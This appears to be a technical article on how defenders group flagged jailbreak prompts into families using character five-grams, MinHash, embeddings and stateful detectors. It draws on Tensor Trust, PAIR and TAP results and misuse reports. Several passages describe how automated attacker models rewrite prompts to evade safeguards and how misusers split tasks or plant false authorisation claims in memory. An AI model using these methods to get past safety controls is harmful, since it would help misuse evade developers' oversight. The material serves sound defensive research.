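# Grouping jailbreak prompts that share no wording: machine paraphrase, ciphers, translation and optimised suffixes

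## How flagged prompts are grouped by their wording

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safety training or filters should have withheld. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and many also run classifiers, which are separate models that read messages and block or flag whatever looks dangerous. The flagged prompts go into a log, and much of the work of analysing it is deciding which prompts are versions of the same attack.

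Most jailbreaks have two parts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) treats a malicious prompt as two strings joined together, a payload that states the forbidden request and an exploit that gets it past the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a short analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, more plainly describes a jailbreak as extra text wrapped round a request that the model would refuse if it arrived alone. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has forbidden a chatbot to discuss bread. The payload could be "How long should sourdough rise?", and the exploit could be a page of role-play, pasted in front of the question, that casts the chatbot as a ship's baker.

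A universal exploit works with many payloads. JailbreakChat, a website that collected such prompts in 2023, carried a popular one with a marked blank at the end for the user's own request. A single-purpose exploit fits only one request. Piet and colleagues left single-purpose jailbreaks out of their dataset, reasoning that an exploit nobody can reuse or pass on takes too much effort to be common. That is sensible for prompts people write by hand, but software has reduced the effort needed to write a jailbreak.

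Researchers score attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer, though what counts as harmful varies. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of jailbreaks shared online, counted a success only when the model actually answered the question, so a general description without the steps was a failure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its first "Constitutional Classifiers" cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

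A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small rate produces many wrong flags. At 0.1%, a rate at which Piet and colleagues ran their best detector, a million harmless prompts produce a thousand wrong flags. Developers sometimes accept a higher rate. In 2026 Anthropic set a wider safety margin for its model Claude Fable 5 than for earlier ones, knowing that the cybersecurity classifiers would block more innocent requests. The log of flagged prompts is therefore long and includes some that are not attacks.

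Grouping flagged prompts shortens the review. CNAS quotes Anthropic's figures for one red-teaming campaign, in which testers deliberately attacked a system and made 198,000 attempts in a little over 1,700 hours. A reviewer who spent one minute on each attempt would need 3,300 hours, nearly twice as long as the testers took. If the attempts fall into families, sets of prompts that the developer treats as one attack, the reviewer can read one or two from each. Grouping also makes repairs easier, since a developer who knows that 300 prompts carry one exploit can retrain a classifier on all 300 together. The bounty programme Anthropic described in May 2025 offered substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks in particular because fixing one of those blocks the most attacks.

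Grouping prompts into families also lets researchers measure how far an attack has spread. Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all from December 2022 to December 2023. They scored the similarity of every pair using edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other), linked the pairs that scored above 0.5, and ran an algorithm that found 131 densely linked groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts had shared each of these small groups over 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The earliest large group appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and its variants began to appear on other forums about a month later.

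### Near-duplicates, step by step

Comparing every pair is practical for 1,405 prompts, which make just under a million pairs. A million prompts make half a trillion pairs, which would take one machine almost six days to compare at a microsecond each, according to *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a standard textbook on mining large datasets. The chapter also describes the usual solution, which engineers first built for web pages and which works just as well on prompts.

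The first step is to cut each text into overlapping runs of characters. With runs of five, "water the plants" gives twelve five-grams, including "water", "ater ", "ter t" and "er th", with spaces counted as characters. Runs must be long enough that any given run is unlikely to appear in a given text. The textbook's rule of thumb is to treat English as if it had only 20 characters, which allows 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different five-grams. That is plenty for a text the length of an email, but for research articles the textbook suggests runs of nine.

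Each text is now a set of five-grams. The Jaccard similarity, J, of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. "Water the plants" and "water the whisky" share six five-grams out of eighteen, so J = 0.33. "Water the plants" and "give the shrubs a drink" share only one out of thirty, the five-gram " the ", so J = 0.03. The second pair scores lower even though its two texts mean the same thing, because the method measures surface form, the characters and words of a text, which the textbook explicitly distinguishes from meaning.

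Storing every set in full takes several times the space of the texts, so the next step, MinHash, replaces each set with a short list of numbers. Andrei Broder invented it in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used it to remove duplicate pages from its results, according to *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023). A hash function gives each five-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for that five-gram. For each text, the software keeps only the smallest number. When the five-grams of two texts are pooled, each one is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts' minimums match exactly when the five-gram with that number occurs in both texts. The chance of a match is therefore the fraction of the pool that the texts share, which is J.

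A single match or mismatch gives a poor estimate of J, so the software repeats the comparison with k different hash functions and uses the fraction that match as its estimate. The standard error is √(J(1−J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a project that cleaned a large body of Somali web text, used 64 functions, which gives an error of about 0.06 at J = 0.5. With 100 functions, the error would be 0.05.

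That leaves the half-trillion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of them. Cut each text's list of numbers, its signature, into b bands of r numbers, and for each band put texts into the same bucket when all r numbers agree. Any two texts that share a bucket in at least one band become a candidate pair, and the software never looks at the rest. The probability follows in a few lines. One number agrees with probability J, so a whole band agrees with probability J^r and fails to agree with probability 1 − J^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The chance that a pair becomes a candidate is

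1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

Leskovec (2025), in *Mining Massive Datasets*, a Stanford lecture course, gives an example with signatures of 100 numbers split into 20 bands of 5. A pair with J = 0.8 matches in any one band with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Only about one such pair in 3,000 matches in none of the 20 bands.

| Jaccard similarity of the pair | Chance of becoming a candidate (20 bands of 5) |
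|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The curve is steep but has no sharp cutoff, and its position depends on the choice of bands. Ten bands of ten numbers would let through almost no pairs at 0.3 but would also miss about a third of the pairs at 0.8.

Last, the software computes the exact similarity of each candidate pair, discards pairs below a threshold, and treats the rest as near-duplicates. The threshold is a matter of judgement. *SomaliWeb v1* set it at 0.80, found 196,575 of about 1.08 million documents in 82,679 clusters, and kept one document from each cluster. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which sorted attacks from an online game with five-grams and MinHash, used 0.6.

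### Why length matters

Whether all this works on jailbreaks depends mostly on how long the exploit is compared with the payload. Take two prompts that open with the same exploit of s characters and end with different payloads of p characters each. A text of n characters has n − 4 five-grams, so the shared exploit contributes s − 4 to both sets. Each prompt then adds p five-grams of its own, counting the few that straddle the join. If the payloads have no five-grams in common, and no five-gram repeats, the similarity is (s − 4)/(s − 4 + 2p). For anything longer than a sentence the fours hardly matter, which leaves

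J ≈ s/(s + 2p).

Two prompts that share a 2,000-character role-play but have different 80-character payloads score 2,000/2,160, or 0.93, which makes a miss practically impossible with 20 bands of 5. This length is realistic for 2023, since the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (the word-pieces that models read), very roughly 2,200 characters. People were pasting long scripts and changing the last line, and software built to find copied web pages detects this easily.

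The formula also gives the shortest exploit the method can group at a given threshold. To reach 0.6, the exploit must be at least three times as long as the payload; to reach 0.8, eight times. With 80-character payloads, that means 240 and 640 characters. A one-line exploit of 100 characters scores only 0.38, even though both prompts contain it word for word. Long payloads also lower the score. If each user pastes a different 3,000-character document into the request, the score for the 2,000-character role-play drops to 0.25.

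Light editing, on the other hand, has little effect on the grouping, even when it gets a prompt past a filter. Replacing a five-letter word changes only the nine five-grams that overlap it. Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in their most effective jailbreaks, and the success rate against a November 2023 version of ChatGPT rose from 0.477 to 0.857, apparently because the edits evaded a safeguard that OpenAI had not disclosed. In a 2,000-character prompt, 10% is about 33 words, and replacing them would change about 300 five-grams. The two versions would still share about 1,700 of their combined 2,300 five-grams, a similarity of 0.74, and the banding would match them about 99% of the time.

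### Matching by meaning instead

The usual alternative to counting characters is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested four embedding models for detecting jailbreaks, which produce lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows from the same starting point. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A decent embedding model should put "water the plants" close to "give the shrubs a drink" and far from a sentence about whisky.

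K-means is a common way to group embeddings. The analyst picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centre points among the embeddings. It assigns each text's embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Anthropic's Clio system clusters conversation summaries this way.

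Standard k-means puts every text in a group, even one that resembles nothing else in the log, whereas near-duplicate detection leaves such a text ungrouped. The k-means groups also change with the choice of k. With a Jaccard score, a reviewer can highlight the passage two prompts share, but a cosine of 0.9 doesn't show why they are close. They may use the same trick, ask for the same thing, or both be long stories on the same subject.

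That last possibility is a real problem. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by embedding, most of the jailbreaks landed near ordinary prompts that asked the chatbot to play a character in a game or story. Prompt length is another problem. Two of the four models that Galinkin and Sablotny tried accept at most 512 tokens, which is shorter than the average jailbreak in that collection. If the software cuts off the excess, it removes the end of the prompt, which is often where the payload is.

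### What "the same family" can mean

So far "the same attack" has meant the same wording. Developers also use the phrase for prompts that share a technique for getting past the safeguards, such as role-play or encoding, and for prompts that share a goal, which is what the user is trying to obtain, however they word it.

In the earlier example of the chatbot that may not discuss bread, one user pastes the ship's-baker script and asks about sourdough. Another pastes the same script and asks about croissants. These two prompts share wording and technique but have different goals. A third user writes a new story, about a monastery kitchen, and asks about sourdough. That prompt has the same technique and goal as the first but shares almost no text with it. A fourth user puts the sourdough question into a cipher, with no story, so that prompt shares only its goal with the first.

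Analysts encounter cases like the monastery one in practice. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) describes a safety researcher using a visual tool to search a large set of chatbot conversations. The researcher found a successful jailbreak that shared no long passage with any jailbreak already on file. Comparing it with a reported one showed that both told the chatbot to play a character in the same kind of scene. The researcher filed it as a distinct class, which was correct by wording, although the technique was the same. A developer who had already trained the model against that sort of role-play would want to know that it had come back.

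Whether to group prompts by wording, technique or goal depends on what the developer plans to do. Shared wording is enough for a filter that blocks a circulating script. Judging how serious a jailbreak is requires grouping by technique. Anthropic's 2026 draft severity scale, for example, scores how many distinct tasks the same technique works on, among other things, and counting those tasks requires recognising the technique across prompts. Someone investigating an account mostly cares about the goal.

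The distinction rarely caused trouble with the copied scripts of 2023, because prompts that shared a script also shared its technique. In automated attacks, prompts can share a technique or a goal without sharing wording. An attacker can have a language model write a new exploit for every attempt, put the request into cipher, translate it, or attach a string of gibberish tuned by an optimiser. If two prompts carry the same 80-character payload inside two new 2,000-character exploits, the payload is now the shared part, and the length formula gives a similarity of 80/(80 + 4,000), or 0.02. At that similarity, 20 bands of 5 would pick up about six pairs in a hundred million. Real English prompts would score somewhat higher because they share five-grams like " the ", but so would unrelated prompts. Every attempt then enters the log as a one-off prompt, meaning one with no near-duplicate, and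 500 attempts by one person look like 500 unrelated events. The defender then has to work out whether wording, technique or goal can still be used to group prompts that are all newly generated.

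## Human-written attacks in an online game

People who attack chatbots by hand copy one another, so grouping by wording is most likely to work on their attacks. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues measured this copying in Tensor Trust, a browser game that researchers released in 2023 to study prompt injection. A prompt injection is an input that leads a language model to ignore its instructions. In the game those instructions come from another player rather than from a developer's safety training, so the attacks are closely related to jailbreaks but not identical to them.

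Each player owns a virtual bank account and writes a defence for it, made up of an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. A language model guards the account and should reply "access granted" only when someone enters the code. An attacker picks another player's account and submits text, which the game inserts between the two instructions. If the model replies "access granted", the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Some attackers get the model to output those words without the code, and others get it to reveal the code, which they then enter.

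These rules make it easier to group attacks by wording. Every player wants the same two-word reply, so the payload is tiny and a long attack consists almost entirely of the exploit. When two players use the same exploit, their texts contain little else that can differ.

The game's database holds 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About three quarters are attacks on other players, and 7.9% of these succeeded. The rest are tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area. Chen and colleagues counted 271,378 distinct texts, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

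They sorted these into families in order of first appearance. Each text joined the family whose founder, meaning its first text, was most similar to it, if the estimated Jaccard similarity was at least 0.6. Otherwise it started a new family. Because the rule compares texts only with founders, it can split a long series of small edits. The tenth version may be nearly identical to the ninth but too different from the founder to join its family.

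The result was 121,226 families, the largest with 1,667 texts. The average is 2.2 texts per family, so most families are small. After counting one text for each family, 150,152 texts remain, and a family of nine includes eight of those, so at most 18,769 families, or about 15%, can have nine or more texts. Some of the small families are probably password guesses, since the count covers every text players submitted. A ten-character guess has six five-grams, and two different guesses may share none.

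### Are the families right?

When this method groups two prompts together, a reviewer can nearly always trust the match. A research assistant checked pairs of texts without knowing which ones the software had grouped. In 98% of the 130 pairs from the same family, both texts used the same technique, and the assistant judged every pair to be edited copies. Among the 40 pairs that included a text only just above the threshold, 95% shared a technique.

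The 0.6 threshold is less reliable at separating prompts than at grouping them. The assistant also read 30 pairs that this threshold had separated but a threshold of 0.5 would have joined. Of these, 73% used the same technique, and again all of them read as edited copies. With 30 pairs, the true figure could be from about 56% to 86%, but even at the low end the threshold splits many attacks that belong together. The check covered only pairs that fell just short of the threshold, so it can't be used to estimate how many attacks share a technique but no wording.

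Some attacks that use the same trick fall into different families. Chen and colleagues' list of the most reused texts has five entries, each from a different family, and two of them pad the text with long runs of a repeated character. A person would notice the padding at once, but it barely affects Jaccard similarity, even when it fills most of a prompt, because a set counts each five-gram once and a run of 250 identical characters contains only one distinct five-gram.

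A looser threshold would group some of these attacks together again, but it would also make the families less useful for repairs. After a player's defence failed, Chen and colleagues checked whether the player edited it within a week. They compared how often attacks from the same family succeeded against that player before and after the edit, and subtracted the change in the family's success rate against other players over the same periods. The table gives the extra fall in attack success against the player who made the repair, with 95% intervals.

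| How texts count as the same attack | Families | Texts per family | Extra fall in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 98,695 | 2.7 | 16.5 (6.2 to 29.0) |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 121,226 | 2.2 | 24.5 (13.3 to 36.2) |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 163,976 | 1.7 | 37.8 (26.9 to 50.1) |
| Identical text | 271,378 | 1.0 | 47.4 (35.9 to 60.9) |

Repairs worked best against the exact text that had led to them and less well as the definition of a family widened. Each row draws on a somewhat different set of 126 to 203 break-ins, so the differences between rows are approximate. Still, a developer who wants one fix to cover a whole family has a reason to keep families narrow, although this produces more of them. At 0.8, at least 56,574 families, over a third, must consist of a single text.

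### Why players' attacks repeat

Players could read a history of the attacks on their account, which showed the full text of each attack, the model's reply and whether the attack had succeeded. The game's designers meant this to help players repair their defences, and also expected them to reuse what they read.

To measure reuse, Chen and colleagues took each attack of at least 40 characters that a player received for the first time. They matched it with up to five texts that other people had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours and that this player had not received. Within a week, players attacked someone else with 10.0% of the texts that had beaten them but only 0.03% of the matched texts, so coincidence and current trends explain very little of the copying.

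Of the reuse within two weeks of a successful attack, 81% happened on the first day. Across all received attacks, 64% of the reused texts matched the original character for character, and the rest differed only in capitals or spacing. Near-duplicate software easily detects such copies.

Failed attacks spread much less, even when they looked successful. The game counted an attack as a success only if the model replied with exactly "access granted". If the model added a friendly offer of help, the attacker got no money. Chen and colleagues call these cases near-misses. Their research assistant read 104 such replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. Players reused only 1.0% of near-misses and 0.7% of plain failures, a difference indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for the text, the defence and the sender.

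After 58% of near-misses, the same attacker broke into the account within an hour, almost always with a different text. In those cases, players later reused the successful text 18% of the time and the near-miss 1.4% of the time. But near-misses led players to try other texts from the same family about as often as successes did. A family can therefore grow out of a failed attempt, so failed attempts are worth keeping in the log.

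Among 300,092 attacks on other players, excluding very short texts and those that contained the access code, texts that the attacker had earlier received from someone else made up 8.9% of the attacks but 23.2% of the successes. In 74.5% of the attacks, the attacker was the first to submit the text, and these attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with the texts that several players used, because they are more likely to work.

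### Jailbreaks that people shared online

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks, which Piet and colleagues later reused in *JailbreaksOverTime*. These jailbreaks also fall into a few large groups and many small ones. Only 0.457% of all pairs met the edit-distance threshold, which gave about 4,500 links.

To divide the linked prompts into communities, the researchers used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for the division with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that would fall there if the links joined prompts at random. In its simplest form it is

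Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²],

where the sum runs over communities, m is the total number of links, L is the number inside a community and d is the number of link-ends attached to its members. Take four prompts joined in two separate pairs. Putting each pair in its own community gives Q = 0.5, and putting all four together gives 0. Louvain starts with every prompt alone and moves prompts into neighbouring communities as long as Q rises. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process.

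The resulting 131 communities have a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 communities, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. Unlike the founder rule in the Tensor Trust study, this method can keep a long series of edits together, because a prompt needs links to some members of its community but not necessarily to the first.

Shen and colleagues do not report how many prompts were left outside the 131 communities. The average community has at most 10.7 prompts, which would be the figure if none were left out. There are about six links per prompt, but 50 prompts that all resemble one another would account for 1,225 links, and many other prompts could have none. The groups may well be larger than in Tensor Trust simply because people post the jailbreaks they think are worth sharing, whereas the game recorded every failed attempt.

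Against the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, prompts from small communities worked almost as well as those from large ones. Prompts from the 11 largest communities had an average success rate of 0.685, compared with 0.644 for a sample of 129 prompts from the others. Against the November version, which apparently had a new safeguard, the averages fell to 0.103 and 0.162. The best prompt from a large community then had a success rate of 0.477, compared with 0.867 for the best from a small one. That gap is partly due to chance, since the researchers tested more than twice as many prompts from small communities, but it is also consistent with a fix that targeted popular prompts and left some rare ones working.

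### How much real misuse is automated?

Criminals may not have the same reasons to share prompts as players and hobbyists do. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, examines prompt logs left behind by people who used AI coding tools for fraud, malware and hacking. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, users claimed to have permission, saying that they owned the equipment or were taking part in a hacking competition or bug-bounty programme, and the models often complied.

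This is human misuse, but grouping by wording would not work well on it. Suppose two people put the same 40-character claim of ownership in front of two different 300-character requests. By the length formula, their similarity is 40/(40 + 600), or 0.06. Real users would also phrase the claim differently, which would lower the similarity further. A reviewer could instead group such prompts by technique, since the technique is easy to name, but honest security testers make the same claims, and Cisco Talos could not always tell whether a user was working for a client.

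Some users divided a job across several sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. The operators of one hacking toolkit gave narrow tasks to more than a dozen AI agents and described them with neutral verbs. A defender who finds nothing suspicious in any one prompt would have to connect the requests through the account. Another user saved a claim of authorisation in the assistant's memory, where it applied to every later session. Near-duplicate software would easily find the repeated claim if the developer logs the saved instructions with each prompt.

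Cisco Talos gives no percentages and does not say how many logs it studied. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the users had exposed the logs online by mistake, so the sample leans towards careless people, who may be less likely to use ciphers.

Skilled attackers do use ciphers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. The researchers chose the jailbreaks for variety, so this proportion doesn't show how common ciphers are in ordinary traffic. It does suggest that plain claims of permission are no longer enough once safeguards are strong.

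Less experienced attackers mostly use role-play and fiction. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,364 conversations from 48 master's students, who each had two hours to attack an Italian-language model. Role-play and fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations, and encoding or other disguises in 10%. Only 51 conversations relied mainly on ready-made triggers that earlier researchers had found by automated search, though these had the highest success rate, at 23.5%. The students had neither the time nor the computing power to search for new triggers, so the low number does not show a lack of interest.

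*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, finds that most attack methods in the literature still depend heavily on strategies that people devised. The prompts these methods produce tend to reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

The best figures on automation come from Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users and found that only 5.2% of the users automated their attacks. They looked for automation mainly in the number of requests, spread of internet addresses and regularity of timing, then had language models judge the likely cases. They acknowledge that this method probably counted some manual sessions as automated.

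A small share of users can send a large share of the prompts. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, or 18% of the total. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average cannot hold for all 868 automated sessions, because that would imply almost twice as many attempts as the platform recorded, but it is believable that automated sessions had far more attempts than manual ones.

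Automated attacks can still be grouped by wording when the software reuses phrases. In one session on Crucible, a script made 614 attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a database table, mostly by varying the same few phrases. A defender could group many of those attempts with five-grams. Grouping becomes difficult when the software writes something new each time. If one account in 20 did that, and sent 20 times as many prompts as each of the others, one-off prompts from those accounts would make up about half the log.

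## Prompts rewritten by an attacker model

Since 2023, researchers have had language models do the rewriting that Tensor Trust players did by hand. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, PAIR, which uses three models. An attacker model receives one forbidden request and writes a prompt meant to get the target chatbot to answer it. A judge model reads the prompt and the target's reply and decides whether the target gave the forbidden help. If it did, the search stops. Otherwise, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes another prompt.

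The attacker model receives the whole history of its attempts, but the target receives only the latest prompt. Each attempt therefore appears in the developer's log as a separate conversation, with no reference to the previous one.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a method called TAP. In PAIR, each prompt leads to one new prompt. In TAP, the attacker model writes several new versions at each step, so the attempts branch into a tree. The judge first discards any draft that no longer asks for the same information as the original request. For a request about how long sourdough should rise, it would keep a story in which a ship's baker explains rising times and discard one about the history of ships' ovens. The remaining drafts go to the target, the judge scores the replies, and the attacker model continues from only the highest-scoring prompts.

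Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 requests. For each method, the table shows the share of requests the target answered and the average number of prompts it received per request.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: prompts sent | TAP: success | TAP: prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
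| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

These averages include the requests on which a method failed. Chao and colleagues averaged over PAIR's successes only and found 10 to 56 prompts per success, depending on the target. They allowed at most 90 prompts per request.

Most of the prompts these methods send fail, so a defender who studies only the successful ones ignores nearly everything the attacker sent. Against GPT-4o, TAP sent about 810 prompts for the 50 requests, and 47 of them worked, or one in 17. Against Claude 3 Opus, it sent about 5,810, and 30 worked, or one in 194.

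### Results on newer models

The targets in that table date from 2023 and 2024, and TAP does much worse on at least one later model. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them all on ten models. Their version of TAP had a success rate of 86% on GPT-4o but 0% on GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. The six attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's replies, including PAIR and TAP, averaged 71.5% on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1. Since TAP scored 0% on GPT-5.1, the other five must have averaged about 32% on that model.

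PAIR's success against 2025 models varies widely by model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried it on 50 difficult biology questions, chosen because safety-trained models refuse them, with at most twelve queries per question. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 13.3% with PAIR. OpenAI's o3 went from 31.3% to 46.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 64.7% to 88.0%. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses counted as successes, but the attacker model was small, and a stronger one might well have done better. The security company Group-IB cites a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* in which large reasoning models, acting as attackers without human help, jailbroke other AI systems 97% of the time.

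Better safeguards also make jailbreaks take longer to find. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for the research group FAR.AI, described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its testers jailbroke every leading model they tried, but for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. For an automated attack, a longer search means more failed attempts in the log, as TAP's results on Claude 3 Opus suggest.

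### Why the successful prompts share so little wording

When someone uses a script from JailbreakChat for 100 requests, the log contains 100 copies of it. PAIR starts again for every request, with an empty conversation for the attacker model. The model writes with some randomness, which Chao and colleagues wanted because it produces more varied prompts. The scenario also changes to suit the request, so a ship's baker who fits a question about sourdough would probably not appear in one about tax. Because the search stops once it succeeds, each request usually yields one working prompt, and near-duplicate software has no second copy to match it with.

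The payload is often part of the scenario too. Halfway through a machine-written story, a character may make the forbidden request in different words, so a reviewer can't cleanly separate the exploit from the payload. Such a prompt serves only one request, and a test that finds reusable exploits by swapping in other payloads will miss it.

Nobody seems to have published a near-duplicate rate for the prompts that PAIR or TAP produces, either across requests or between one revision and the next, so it is uncertain how much wording these prompts share in practice. Researchers often measure how varied machine-written texts are with self-BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences each text shares with the others, or with the average distance between embeddings. Because both measures are averages, a set of 1,000 prompts could look very varied on either one and still contain 50 near-copies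 of one prompt, which a defender would want to find. It would be easy to test for near-copies directly by running PAIR on a few hundred requests, putting the successful prompts through MinHash and counting the matches.

### What may still recur

The attacker model's instructions vary much less than the prompts it writes. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions for PAIR, based on logical argument, endorsement by an authority, and role-play. Anyone who runs the published software unchanged uses these instructions, so a reviewer could in principle sort the resulting prompts into three groups by technique.

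Those groups would be very broad. Fang and colleagues placed PAIR and TAP in a class of attacks that wrap the request in a story, role or document, and that class contains 11 of their 30 attacks. Many harmless prompts also ask for role-play.

Vocabulary might be more specific to jailbreaks. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, compared keywords and found that jailbreaks, unlike ordinary prompts, tend to name OpenAI and mention ethics. They also trained a classifier on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the type they had left out. In five such tests, it caught 92% to 100% of the jailbreaks. However, a separate model had assigned most of the type labels, with somewhat over 80% accuracy, so the training data probably still contained some examples of the type left out.

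Most of those jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, in which people often argue openly with the chatbot's rules. A machine-written story about a bakery need not mention OpenAI. An attacker model may repeat certain patterns, such as an opening or a few names for most of its characters, and these could link prompts from different accounts. But the patterns would probably disappear if the attacker switched to another model.

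The goal is more stable, at least in TAP, because the judge removes drafts that stray from it. Without this check, TAP sent GPT-4 Turbo 55.4 prompts per request instead of 22.5 and succeeded less often.

PAIR has no such check, and the goal of its prompts can drift. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) ran PAIR for longer than usual against Llama 2. After a few refusals, the attacker model tended to avoid more of them by asking for something milder than the original request. Only 11% of the successes came after the third attempt in a line of revisions. A defender who groups PAIR's attempts by goal should therefore expect the early ones to group together best. Leaving some later attempts out of the group does little harm, since few of them work.

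### The trail of attempts

Successive attempts in one account may resemble each other even when the successful prompt resembles nothing in any other account. Suppose someone runs PAIR against the chatbot that may not discuss bread. The first attempt is "Write a scene in which a ship's baker teaches a boy to make bread." The chatbot refuses, and the attacker model replaces "make bread" with "prove dough". The two versions share 51 of their 74 distinct five-grams, a Jaccard similarity of 0.69, and 20 bands of 5 would match them about 97% of the time. Another person running PAIR with the same goal sends "As a food historian, list the steps monks followed for their loaves." This prompt shares no five-grams with either of the others.

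Chao and colleagues found that PAIR works best as many short searches in parallel, so a real account's trail would be less tidy, with many seemingly unrelated openings, each followed by a few revisions. Near-duplicate software could connect the revisions to their openings, but a reviewer would have to connect the openings to one another by noticing that they all ask for the same thing. That is easier within one account than across the whole log, since there are fewer prompts to compare and a person who asks about bread in 30 different stories stands out.

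*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) presents a defence based on the assumption that iterative jailbreak attacks send a stream of slightly altered prompts. A small model rewrites every incoming prompt before the target model sees it. When the target refuses, the defence treats the prompt as an attack and adjusts the small model so that slight variations will also be refused. Many similar prompts in a row could push the small model too far in one direction, so the defence weakens any adjustment that resembles earlier ones.

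The researchers tested this on five attacks, including PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from handwritten jailbreaks. Against AutoDAN, the share of answers that a safety classifier judged harmful fell from 0.67 without a defence to 0.40 with the rewriting model alone, and to 0.23 when the model also kept adjusting. It is unclear why the adjustments helped, because the test shuffled attacks on many different requests together with harmless prompts, and each adjustment carried over to everything that followed. The improvement may come from features that all of AutoDAN's prompts share, rather than from the resemblance between one revision and the next. Such features would be even more useful for grouping, because they would also appear in prompts from other accounts.

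### Comparing each query with the sender's earlier ones

A stateful detector keeps a record of past queries and judges each new one against it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the idea for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker wants to alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the labels has to submit a long series of nearly identical pictures to find the right alteration. Each picture looks harmless by itself, but the series is easy to recognise as an attack.

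The detector stores each account's recent queries. When a new picture x arrives, it finds the k stored pictures most similar to x and averages their distances from it:

d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖,

where the sum runs over those k pictures and E is an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers much as an embedding model does with text. If d falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the provider can close the account. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that ordinary pictures arriving in random order would trigger it 0.1% of the time.

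They used an encoder because comparing pixels is easy to defeat. Rotating a picture slightly changes most of its pixels, though it still looks the same. Storing encodings instead of pictures also saved space and reduced the privacy risk of keeping users' queries. Paraphrasing a prompt similarly changes most of its five-grams but keeps its meaning, so a stateful detector for chatbots should probably compare embeddings as well as wording.

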